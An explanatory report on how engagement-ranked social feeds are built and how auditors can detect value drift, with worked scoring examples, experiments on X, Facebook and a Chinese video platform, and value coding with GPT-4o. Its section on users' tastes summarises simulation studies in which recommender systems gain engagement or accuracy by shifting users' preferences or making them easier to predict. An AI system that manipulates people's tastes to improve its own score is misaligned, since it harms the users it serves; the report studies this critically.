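# Auditing engagement-ranked feeds for value drift, and what such drift does to user retention

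## How engagement ranking works and what value drift means

A social media feed is a list of posts, videos or other items that a service selects and orders for one user at one moment. Some feeds show the newest post first, but most large services order items mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that this user will click, like, comment, share or keep watching. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, dates the switch to engagement ranking to 2016 for Instagram and Twitter and to 2021 for Reddit.

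A ranking system is the software that scores and orders the items in a feed, and companies retune it often. Meta warns in *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public description of its short-video feed, that the models and their inputs change frequently. Companies can make such changes without announcing them, and over months the changes can alter the kinds of content a service promotes. A lasting alteration of this kind is called value drift. To find it, an auditor, such as a regulator or a university group, first has to know how a feed is produced.

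### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

A large service holds far more posts than it can score while a user waits. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports that LinkedIn, with 1.2 billion members, has a few hundred milliseconds to rank a feed. The system therefore starts with a fast, crude selection called retrieval or candidate generation. It gathers posts from accounts the user follows and strangers' posts that resemble ones the user has engaged with, and cuts the pool to a few hundred. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that this step can run quickly because it only has to choose posts, not order them. Some services cut more than once. On Facebook Reels, for example, a lightweight model keeps roughly 10 to 100 videos. Posts cut early never reach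 the final ranking, so a change to retrieval can alter a feed just as a change to the ranking formula can.

A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each remaining candidate post. It extrapolates from records of how similar users responded to similar posts. Meta lists ten of the predictions behind Reels, including how long the user will watch a video, whether they will like it, and whether they will hide it or ask to see fewer videos of the same kind.

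What remains is to turn these predictions into a single number per post. The formula that does so is the value model, and its core is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ + quality and other terms

Each p is a predicted probability (or a predicted amount, such as seconds of viewing), and each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this sum as the core of Instagram's feed, though the live version also multiplies some groups of terms. A quality term might lower the score of likely spam, and a prediction that the user will hide the post would carry a negative weight. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a full ranking system often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments. The service then shows posts in order of score, after applying final rules that, for example, stop one account from filling the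 screen. Outsiders rarely see the weights, but X has published some of its own, which *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) used in a reconstruction of X's ranker.

A feed's ranking can depend heavily on one weight, as an example with two invented posts shows. One post is a video on fixing a bicycle brake, and the other is a complaint about parking in the user's town. Likes have a weight of 1, comments 2, and a separate quality score 0.1.

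| | Repair video | Parking complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Predicted chance of a comment | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Quality score | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Score with comment weight 2 | 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.200 | 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.190 |
| Score with comment weight 2.5 | 0.10 + 0.025 + 0.08 = 0.205 | 0.06 + 0.125 + 0.03 = 0.215 |

The video ranks first when the comment weight is 2. The two posts tie at a weight of 2.25, so when an engineer raises the weight to 2.5, the complaint moves to the top, even though neither the posts nor the user has changed. Across millions of feeds, posts that draw comments now rank above posts that draw likes in more of the close cases.

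The order would also flip if the comment weight stayed at 2 but a retrained model predicted a 6% chance of a comment on the complaint instead of 5%. A record of the weights alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a system has drifted.

The same weight can also have different effects for different people. Chen and colleagues found that Instagram's like prediction had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habit rather than the post. Likes therefore count for more, relative to the other terms, when the viewer is a habitual liker. To correct for this, the engineers kept the ordinary prediction and added a second term, with its own weight, that rewards a post for exceeding the viewer's usual rate. Because the value model is a formula rather than a trained network, adding such a term is a configuration change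 that can go live within hours.

### Engagement, retention and welfare

Engagement covers any action a user takes on an item, including time spent watching it. A company may want its users to be happy and to come back next year, but it has no good way to trace that outcome to showing one post at one moment. Ranking systems rely on engagement instead because clicks and skips are available within seconds for every post. The Knight First Amendment Institute therefore describes engagement as a proxy for the company's larger goals.

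Retention is whether users keep coming back. Companies usually measure it as daily or monthly active users, or as sessions (separate visits). Retention can fall while engagement rises, since a user may watch for longer on each visit but visit less often. Chen and colleagues use sessions as their best stand-in for daily active users, reasoning that each session is a separate act of returning, so the number of sessions is hard to inflate by reordering posts.

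Other measures try to capture a post's worth regardless of what people do with it. A quality score rates an item, for example on how informative or toxic it is, and is the same for every viewer. It comes from paid raters, hand-written rules or classifiers. In an item survey, a user answers a question about one post. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested three such questions on a large video feed in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They asked whether the video matched the user's interests, whether it was worth the user's time, and how likely the user was to return for more posts like it. Answers to the question about returning correlated with answers to the other two at 0.58 and 0.63, so the three overlap but are not interchangeable. Users answer the question about returning by predicting their own use, so someone who regrets the habit can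 truthfully answer "very likely".

Only a small share of users see a survey, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would answer, and add the prediction to the value model as one more term. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a term. The company's earlier rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that users confirmed fewer than half of the videos the rules marked as good matches. The survey model raised that to 63.2%. However, the survey model takes the main system's engagement predictions as inputs, so a term like this is not a fully independent check on engagement. The predictions can also be weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models typically reached a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers.

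User welfare is how well a service serves people, judged by their own considered opinion or by measured well-being rather than by how much they use it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) describes a similar idea based on people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. The institute holds that engagement with an item does not establish that the item has long-term user value, and that a design is failing its users when meaningful numbers of them regret their time on the service or report a loss of self-control.

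*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) offers a simple way to measure the difference between what people engage with and what they say they want. Young adults had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. They also divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap whenever someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none. A ranking system that learns only from engagement has no data on the preferences people expressed with the coins.

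### What a platform can be said to maximise

Companies run experiments to measure the effect of a change. An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of the service, often for a week or two, and compares the results. Because assignment is random, holidays and news events affect both groups alike, and any difference too large to be luck comes from the change. A holdout keeps a random group of users off one or more changes for months or years, and comparing them with other users measures the combined effect of those changes. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reserves the term "long-term holdout" for holdouts of twelve months or more, and reports that they are much less common than short ones. A single platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms run no holdout longer than a business quarter.

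Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform might be maximising something. Experiments supply the measures for the middle two.

| Level | What it decides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goals | Whether the company or a team is doing well overall | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking content |
| Holdout goals | Whether a team's work over 6 to 12 months made a difference | Change in views, daily active users or quality, against the holdout group |
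| Launch criteria | Whether one new feature goes live | Change in clicks, views or quality in a test of 1 to 2 weeks |
| Ranking weights | Which post comes first for one user | Predicted click, predicted quality |

The claim that a platform maximises retention may be true of its leaders but not of the teams under them. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* describes company leaders who care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for slightly more retention, while their teams often have short-run engagement targets.

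Leaders cannot simply order staff to choose the weights that maximise retention, because nobody knows how to estimate those weights reliably. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can test only a few combinations. Data from ordinary use is plentiful, but it is hard to separate the effect of the weights from unseen differences between people and between sessions.

Launch criteria can vary even within one feed. Instagram's engineers continuously tune the feed's weights against a few headline measures, but they approve each new term on the measure they designed it to move. Chen and colleagues describe one term that predicts whether a viewer will tap for more posts like a recommended one. It went live because it raised a measure of interest in posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.63%, although time spent on the feed fell by 0.118%. Another term compares a post's predicted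 viewing time with the post's average. It left sessions flat, but the company approved it because it rebalanced the feed. Photos, carousels and shorter items moved up, and views rose by 0.665% overall and by 2.21% outside the video viewer.

An auditor should care about events like that second launch, because the mix of content changed while the retention measure did not. The weights alone would not have shown why the company accepted it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* recommends that platforms disclose both their weights and the metrics they use to judge product teams, which would reveal more than the bottom row.

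### What counts as value drift

Value drift is a lasting change in the kinds of content a ranking system favours, given the same available content and the same users. For example, an auditor might run saved copies of a ranking system from January and December on the same pool of posts for the same people. If political posts take 10% of the top places under the January copy and 14% under the December copy, and the difference persists, the system has drifted four percentage points towards politics.

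In symbols, let S(R, C, U) be the share of the top places that a kind of content receives when ranking system R orders content C for users U. Then:

drift = S(R_Dec, C, U) − S(R_Jan, C, U)

An outsider who compares feeds collected in the two months sees something else:

observed change = S(R_Dec, C_Dec, U_Dec) − S(R_Jan, C_Jan, U_Jan)

Here the content and the users have moved along with the ranking system, and the outsider has only the total.

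The definition does not require intent. Software doesn't hold values as a person does, but any ordering of posts promotes some values over others, whether or not anyone chose them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found that its participants' engagement-ranked feeds prioritized individualistic values. When participants chose the values they wanted, the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement order.

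Drift need not be harmful. Meta reports that the survey term in its Reels ranking shifted recommendations from generic popular videos towards niche ones, and that high survey ratings rose by 5.4%. If that shift lasts, it counts as drift, but it is probably welcome.

Several other things can look like drift from the outside. An election or a World Cup fills feeds with related posts even when the ranking system hasn't changed, because people post more about it. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce earlier audits, but the platform and its content had both changed at the same time. Findings from a single audit often held only in the short term.

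Sometimes the average feed changes because the audience does. If casual members leave a forum while devoted ones stay, the average feed will fill with whatever the devoted members like. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of Reddit, found that people's level of activity predicted whether they stayed, while the extremity of their views had no significant association with staying once activity and connections were taken into account. Of those who posted only once, 76% never returned, and the minority who stayed looked little like the wider population. An auditor who averages over whoever is present in each period could find a large change here even if the ranking system had not changed.

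Personalisation is easy to mistake for drift because it changes a feed quickly and visibly. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts that behaved as if they had a particular interest, such as gaming or food. After an initial phase, videos matching that interest rapidly became more frequent. Yet the system may have applied the same rules throughout to a growing record of each account's behaviour. "The same users" in the definition therefore has to mean users with the same histories.

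These causes also affect one another. As an example of how people adapt to a platform, the Knight First Amendment Institute cites US politicians, who learned to be less civil online because uncivil posts drew more attention. If a new ranking weight rewards quarrels, some creators will post more of them, and the ranking system will have caused part of what an auditor records as "change in content".

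This raises the questions of whether an auditor can detect drift in a service whose content and users keep changing, and what happens to retention when a ranking system drifts. Retention can't be used to judge users' welfare, because people may keep returning to a service that serves them worse than it used to.

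## How a ranking system drifts without a decision to change its values

Companies sometimes change what a feed favours on purpose, but drift can also build up without anyone at the company intending it. Staff approve many small changes whose side effects accumulate, and models retrain on behaviour that earlier versions of the feed produced. Meanwhile, creators copy whatever spreads, and users follow new accounts and acquire new tastes. These changes are not themselves value drift, because the definition holds content and users fixed. But they alter the data the ranking system trains on next, so they can lead to drift later.

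The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Field experiments show that a small intervention can change a feed for weeks, that some creators post more when they get more reach, and that users change whom they follow. The claim that small launches compound rests mainly on arithmetic, and only simulations show a ranking system scoring better by changing its users' tastes.

### Many small launches

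Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. The company keeps a change if it improves the target measure and does not visibly harm other measures, but a test can easily miss a small harm.

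Suppose a platform launches 500 ranking changes in a year, and each lowers the average quality of what users see by 0.02%. At the end of the year, quality as a share of its starting level is:

0.9998⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

That is a fall of about 9.5%, yet no single test would have revealed it. If the quality measure's standard deviation across users equals its average, a test with a million users per group can reliably detect only changes of about 0.4% or more. Detecting a 0.02% change would take nearly 400 million users per group.

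The example assumes that every launch pushes quality the same way. If some launches raised quality and others lowered it, most of the effects would cancel. Selecting for engagement can supply a common direction, even if engineers' proposals have no effect on quality on average. Say that the proposals' effects on quality follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1%, and that proposals which raise engagement are slightly more likely to lower quality (a correlation of −0.25). If the company launches every proposal that raises engagement, the average launch changes quality by:

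−0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1% = −0.02%

The launched half has an average engagement effect of 0.8 standard deviations. If the correlation were zero, 500 launches would leave quality within about 2% of its starting level in most years.

These numbers are invented, but there is some evidence that engagement can rise in a short test even when quality falls. Sigerson and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms. After one month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts, so a one-month test would have favoured dropping the terms. But after two years, they were less active than other users. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare overall but more common when a change affects content quality.

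It is harder to tell whether a real platform's launches add up to a loss. Many experiments don't involve ranking, and many never lead to a launch. Companies also launch changes designed to raise quality, such as Meta's survey term for Reels, which can offset losses from other launches. Sigerson and colleagues explicitly leave out the combined effect of many changes. An auditor who read a company's launch records might find 500 reasonable approvals and still not know the combined effect of the approved changes.

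### Retraining on behaviour the system produced

Ranking models learn from how users react to the posts they see, so the training data contain no reactions to posts the system never showed. If a model underrates someone's interest in chess, it will rarely show them chess, and the training data will contain little evidence of the mistake. When something else puts chess in the feed, the user's reactions enter the training data, and the feed may stay changed after the original cause is gone.

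In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a case of this kind on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. The platform randomly chose 10% of its registered users for the campaign. When one of them used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a small constant to the scores of the reminder videos until that person had received one. The campaign therefore promoted at most one video per person, while a typical user sees about 400 videos a day.

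The researchers compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group.

The campaign backfired. During that week, the campaign group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the four in five people in the campaign group who never received a reminder. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign, although three of the six weekly estimates are only weakly significant. After that, there was no detectable difference in total use. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, the last week the researchers measured.

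Luo and colleagues call their explanation forced exploration. In their model, the platform has an estimate, m, of how much users want a certain kind of content, and the true value is θ. New behaviour moves the estimate a fraction ω of the way towards the truth, and ω is larger when the behaviour is more informative. Because retraining and other changes are costly, the platform alters the feed only when the movement exceeds a threshold Δ:

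ω × |θ − m| > Δ

Suppose the true value is 0.5, the estimate is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.05. Ordinary browsing includes little of this content, so ω might be 0.2. The estimate would then move by 0.04, which is below the threshold, so the feed would not change. If a campaign raised ω to 0.5, the estimate would move by 0.10, and the platform would start showing more of the content. On this account, the reminders revealed that users wanted more celebrity videos and similar content than the system had been showing them.

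If that is right, the campaign group's feeds should have shifted towards content that celebrity fans like and stayed that way, which they did. Over the following eight weeks, games had a 3.89% larger share of the campaign group's recommendations than of the control group's, and books had a 2.41% smaller share. Across 38 categories, the biggest gains tended to be in those that celebrity fans had seen most often before the campaign.

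People watched a larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category, and the increase had no significant link to celebrity content. This is evidence against another explanation the researchers considered, that the reminders had simply worked as advertisements for celebrity content. Advertisements should have made people more willing to watch celebrity-related videos in particular. The campaign's ranking boost did not cover live streams, and time spent on them did not change, which counts against a general rise in attachment to the app.

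Other results fit the explanation less well. Celebrity videos' share was only 0.58% larger in the later weeks, a much smaller gain than for games. The model also predicts the largest shifts among users whose interest in celebrities the system had not yet determined. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A simpler possibility is that the reminders kept some people on the app later, and the system then recommended more of what people watch at night. Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign raised use, but forced exploration is only one plausible reason why.

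The experiment is also only indirect evidence of value drift. Both groups used the same platform and much of the same ranking model. If the campaign's data had changed the shared parts of the model, both groups' feeds would have changed and the comparison would have missed it. It could detect only changes tied to each person's own history, which is personalisation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that effects passing through the shared model would make their estimates too low. An auditor should expect the same limitation in any A/B test whose two groups train a common model.

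### Creators learn what travels

Ranking also influences what people post. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from engagement ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. An experiment that moves individual users to a different feed can miss this effect, because both groups' feeds still draw on posts by the same creators. Clementson offers an argument rather than new data, but others have measured how creators respond.

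*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (Lada, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Facebook in which researchers chose 2% of content producers at random and showed their posts to more of their followers. These producers received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than a control group but posted only 0.19% more. When the researchers divided producers by a trait they had identified as important using their model, one group posted about 1.5% more, while the other group's increase of 0.11% was indistinguishable from zero.

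Facebook later used such a model in its feed ranking to reward producers who were likely to create more content if they received more engagement. A term like this can cause drift. If the producers who respond most to attention also tend to post about certain subjects, those subjects will gain reach, even though the term does not take subject matter into account.

Lada and colleagues measured how much producers posted, but not whether they changed what they posted. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compared the print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven major US newspapers between 2017 and 2024. The online headlines had a stronger political slant and a more negative tone. After Facebook announced on 19 July 2022 that it had changed its ranking to reduce political content, the slant of online headlines moved closer to that of print headlines, but the difference in tone did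 not change.

The print headlines make this stronger than a before-and-after comparison alone, because a change in the news itself should have affected both versions. But the result depends on a single announcement, and Facebook had been testing ways to reduce political content since 2021, so the announcement date does not cleanly separate the periods before and after the change.

Shen also estimates that Facebook's ranking gave slanted content nearly three times the weight that readers' own preferences would justify, and that removing this extra weight would eliminate about 90% of the additional online slant. Both estimates come from a structural model, a set of equations for how readers, the platform and newspapers behave, which Shen fitted to the data. They are less certain than the observed change in headlines because they depend on the equations being right.

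### Users follow new accounts and acquire new tastes

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with active US users of X, run in the summer of 2023 without the company's cooperation. The researchers paid participants to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

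Switching on the ranked feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It did not detectably change people's party allegiance or their hostility towards the other party. Switching the feed off had no significant effect on any of these.

Differences in whom people followed help explain the asymmetry. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts at the end of the study, against 8.0% of those who stayed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same kinds of accounts.

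The researchers also used a browser extension to record participants' chronological feeds after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had switched to the algorithmic feed than for people who had not. The chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts in order of time, so this difference reflects whom people followed. Restoring an earlier ranking system would therefore not restore these users' earlier feeds.

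Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that a feed can change its users. But the comparison of followed accounts covers only 556 people who began on the chronological feed, and fewer ran the extension. Participants had also chosen their original feed, and people who avoid the algorithm may react to it differently from people who already use it, which could explain part of the asymmetry. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for demographic differences and the results held, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

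*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated users to explore whether a ranking system can gain from changing people's tastes, which the experiment does not show for X's system. The simulation represents each user's taste as a direction on a circle, which shifts partly towards whatever the user expects the feed to offer. Users choose more predictably in two regions of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from people whose tastes lie there.

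The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises the user's next response, with a long-horizon one, which maximises engagement over a series of choices. They scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations. The last is a rough stand-in for how users' tastes would have changed without a recommender.

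| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by starting tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender achieved the highest engagement, but only because it had moved users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Its items had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less strongly, so limiting a system to immediate responses does not remove the problem. The penalised version kept users much closer to their original tastes, with some loss of engagement. Carroll and colleagues chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system could increase engagement by shifting tastes and would do so. Their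 result shows that engagement can rise as tastes shift, but does not establish that this happens on real platforms.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives a more general account. If a company judges a system by how accurately it predicts clicks, the system can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It might do the latter by strengthening one of their interests, or by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict. A model that trains only on immediate results has no incentive to do this, because the benefit arrives later. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and found that an additional layer of selection can expose it.

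To show this, they trained many models side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Each model trained only on immediate results, but a model whose earlier recommendations happened to make its users more predictable was more likely to survive and be copied. In a simulated news service with 20 models, selection raised accuracy sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The simulation was designed so that recommendations changed users, so it shows only that selection strengthened this effect, and only among models with accuracy above 60%. Moving models between groups of users, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely fixed the problem in simpler tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

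A platform that keeps the winners of thousands of A/B tests is also selecting among versions of a system, and each version usually keeps the same users throughout its test. A version could therefore win because it made its users easier to engage. Krueger and colleagues did not test this on a live platform. Most A/B tests are also short, which limits the effect, since a change in users can help a version win only if it happens before the test ends.

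## Choosing a baseline and measuring the values in a feed

To find out whether a feed has drifted, an auditor must decide what to compare it with and how to score its contents. Tech Policy Press' *Making Amplification Measurable* recommends that researchers measuring algorithmic promotion define the content of interest, choose a baseline, count impressions (each appearance of a post on a user's screen), separate the algorithm's effect from human behaviour, and state the period the measure covers. The article treats human behaviour and the time period as the hard parts. It defines relative algorithmic amplification as the change in a feed's contents when one algorithm replaces another and users behave as before. In value drift, the two algorithms are earlier and later versions of the same ranking system.

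The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* points out that "the algorithm" needs a definition too, because a service delivers posts through several surfaces that use different components. An audit of a service's main feed may reveal nothing about its search results or notifications.

### Four possible baselines

Only a comparison with the same system at an earlier date measures drift directly. Outsiders usually have only old feeds, so their comparisons also pick up changes in content and users. The starting date also matters, because if an audit begins in an election month, the system will later appear to have demoted politics.

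Comparing each month with the previous one can also miss a slow change. Suppose the share of political posts in a feed grows by 0.3 percentage points a month, and the audit can detect only changes of one point or more. No monthly comparison would detect the growth, but by December the share would be 3.3 points higher than in January. An auditor should therefore compare each month with a fixed starting point, although this cannot show whether the feed was good at that point.

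A chronological feed is a useful baseline because an outsider can collect it at the same moment as the ranked feed, so a big news story affects both. The gap between them shows how far ranking departs from what users would get by following accounts. But chronological order favours accounts that post often. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, studied 463 volunteers and found that the most active tenth of the accounts the volunteers followed wrote more than half of the available tweets. Twitter's ranking showed tweets from accounts that posted more than ten times a day about 22% less than their share of the available tweets would imply. One could call that demotion, or a correction for the advantage that chronological order gives those accounts.

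Chronological feeds can also contain more bad material. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which chronological ranking raised the share of views going to untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The ranked feeds in those experiments used quality signals as well as predicted engagement. Platforms' own chronological test groups usually keep some quality filters too, so "chronological" may refer to different kinds of feed in different audits.

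A ranked feed can change whom people follow, as Gauthier and colleagues found on X, so the chronological baseline also changes over longer periods. If both feeds drift in the same direction, the gap between them may stay constant. An auditor can reduce this problem by saving each participant's list of followed accounts at the start and rebuilding the chronological feed from that list in every later wave.

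An auditor can also compare a feed with the platform's stated aims. LinkedIn has said, according to Cunningham and colleagues, that it predicts whether posts share "knowledge and advice" and uses the prediction in ranking. YouTube has described labels for authoritative and for sensationalist videos. An auditor could code LinkedIn feeds for professional advice every quarter and check whether its share is falling. This tests a company against its own statements, which is useful to a regulator. However, many aims are too vague to test, and a feed can satisfy them while changing in ways they don't cover. Companies can also rewrite their aims, so the auditor should keep dated copies.

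Finally, an auditor can ask users what they want to see, post by post or through a questionnaire about their values. A growing gap between the answers and the feed would suggest that the system is moving away from its users' wishes. But people's answers may not predict their behaviour, and some respondents say what they think the researcher wants to hear. The feed may also have changed users' wishes, so it helps to compare later feeds with both their original and current answers. Measuring whether people are better off for using the service requires separate surveys of welfare and regret.

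An audit can combine these baselines. Auditors can compare the feed with its state at the earlier date to establish whether it has changed, then refer to users' stated wishes or the platform's stated aims to help judge the direction of the change.

### The amplification ratio

The amplification ratio is the share of a kind of content among the items shown, divided by its share among the items that could have been shown:

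A = (share of items shown) ÷ (share of items available)

A ratio of 1 means the feed contains a kind of content in proportion to its supply. Bouchaud and colleagues express the same quantity as a percentage above or below 1, so their +50% is a ratio of 1.5.

The ratio is better than a raw share of exposure because it accounts for supply. Suppose political posts make up 10% of the available posts in January and 15% of the feed, a ratio of 1.5. In an election month, they make up 20% of the available posts and 24% of the feed. The ratio has fallen to 1.2, so the feed favours politics less relative to supply, even though the raw share has risen by nine points, which could be mistaken for drift towards politics.

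The two measures can also give different answers about which side a system favours. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues used their browser extension to capture the first 100 posts in each participant's algorithmic and chronological feeds on X. The last column divides the average share in the algorithmic feed by the average share in the chronological feed, which stands in for supply.

| Kind of post | Algorithmic feed | Chronological feed | Ratio |
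|---|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 11.3% | 26.7% | 0.42 |
| From political activists | 27.3% | 21.5% | 1.27 |
| From entertainment accounts | 51.6% | 42.4% | 1.22 |
| Liberal content | 33.0% | 32.0% | 1.03 |
| Conservative content | 17.1% | 14.6% | 1.17 |

The ratios indicate that X favoured conservative content, even though liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the algorithmic feed. An auditor who looked only at raw shares might conclude that X favoured liberal content.

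The denominator is hard to determine because ranked feeds include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and nobody outside the company knows which of these posts the system considered. Bouchaud and colleagues therefore calculated amplification only for followed accounts and simply described the posts from strangers, which made up about 37% of the timelines they collected. The ratios in the table include strangers' posts, so they mix the effects of retrieval and ranking.

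The baseline also depends on the time window used to define "available" posts. Three-quarters of the tweets on participants' screens were less than 12 hours old, but Bouchaud and colleagues compared two weeks of displayed tweets with two weeks of published ones because they regarded the preference for recent posts as part of how the system selects tweets. A shorter window is also defensible, but an auditor who switches between the two will create an apparent change.

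A ratio can also change when the ranking system has not. If political posts made up 80% of the supply, the ratio could not exceed 1.25 even if the feed showed nothing else, so it may fall because a topic has become common. For rare content, a rise in the feed from one post in a thousand to three triples the ratio if supply stays the same. An auditor should report the feed and supply shares alongside the ratio, though fully separating the effects of supply and ranking takes further work.

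Averages can also hide opposite effects. In the Twitter audit, left and centre-left participants saw 21% more content from like-minded accounts than expected from the supply, while centre-right participants saw 24% less, though the centre-right group had only 33 people.

### Scoring posts for values

Counting political posts is fairly simple, but coding the values a post expresses requires a list of values and a way to recognise them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* uses a list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighbouring values reflect similar motives, and opposite values tend to conflict. The 19 values fall into four groups, although a few sit on a boundary between groups.

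| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources (wealth), face (reputation) |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, universal concern (equality and justice), preservation of nature, tolerance |

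The researchers gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o the text, images and links of each post, along with definitions of the values and two examples they had coded themselves. The model scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value. A score of 6 means the post strongly expresses the value, and 0 means the value is absent or the post contradicts it. A post mocking tradition therefore gets the same tradition score as a post unrelated to tradition, so an audit on this scale would miss a rise in attacks on a value.

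The researchers checked GPT-4o's scores on 4,562 posts that at least four people had rated. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single person's ratings differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. The model did worse than an individual person on only three values: stimulation, hedonism and achievement. Hedonism and stimulation were also the two values it scored highest in people's feeds.

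A small average error can mislead when many ratings are zero. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), the source of those human ratings, instead tested whether two raters put the 19 values in a similar order for the same post. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without examples | 0.165 |
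| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after further training on 600 posts | 0.294 |
| Model adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

The ratings came from 1,079 Americans who first had to pass a short training exercise, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all the disagreement. Epstein and colleagues consider the measure harsh because changing one low score can reorder many values. They also found that for eight of the 19 values, how much a person held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. An auditor who uses human raters should therefore keep the mix of raters similar from wave to wave.

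Auditors can still measure drift when agreement is low, because random disagreements tend to average out over thousands of posts and a steady bias affects every wave similarly. But the scores have to track something people can perceive, which re-ranking experiments can test.

In the first experiment in *Value Alignment*, 141 X users saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one that started with posts expressing a value important to them. Participants picked out the value-ranked feed in 76% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They recognised their feed 73% of the time after changing one value, but only about 62% after changing several.

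The researchers also measured how the content changed for 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders. They added up each value's scores across the feed, giving more weight to posts near the top. On this scale, the largest possible increase was 42.4. Self-transcendence values rose by 4.5 on average and openness to change by 3.8, compared with 1.3 each for conservation and self-enhancement. All four rose because re-ranking favoured posts that expressed any values at all.

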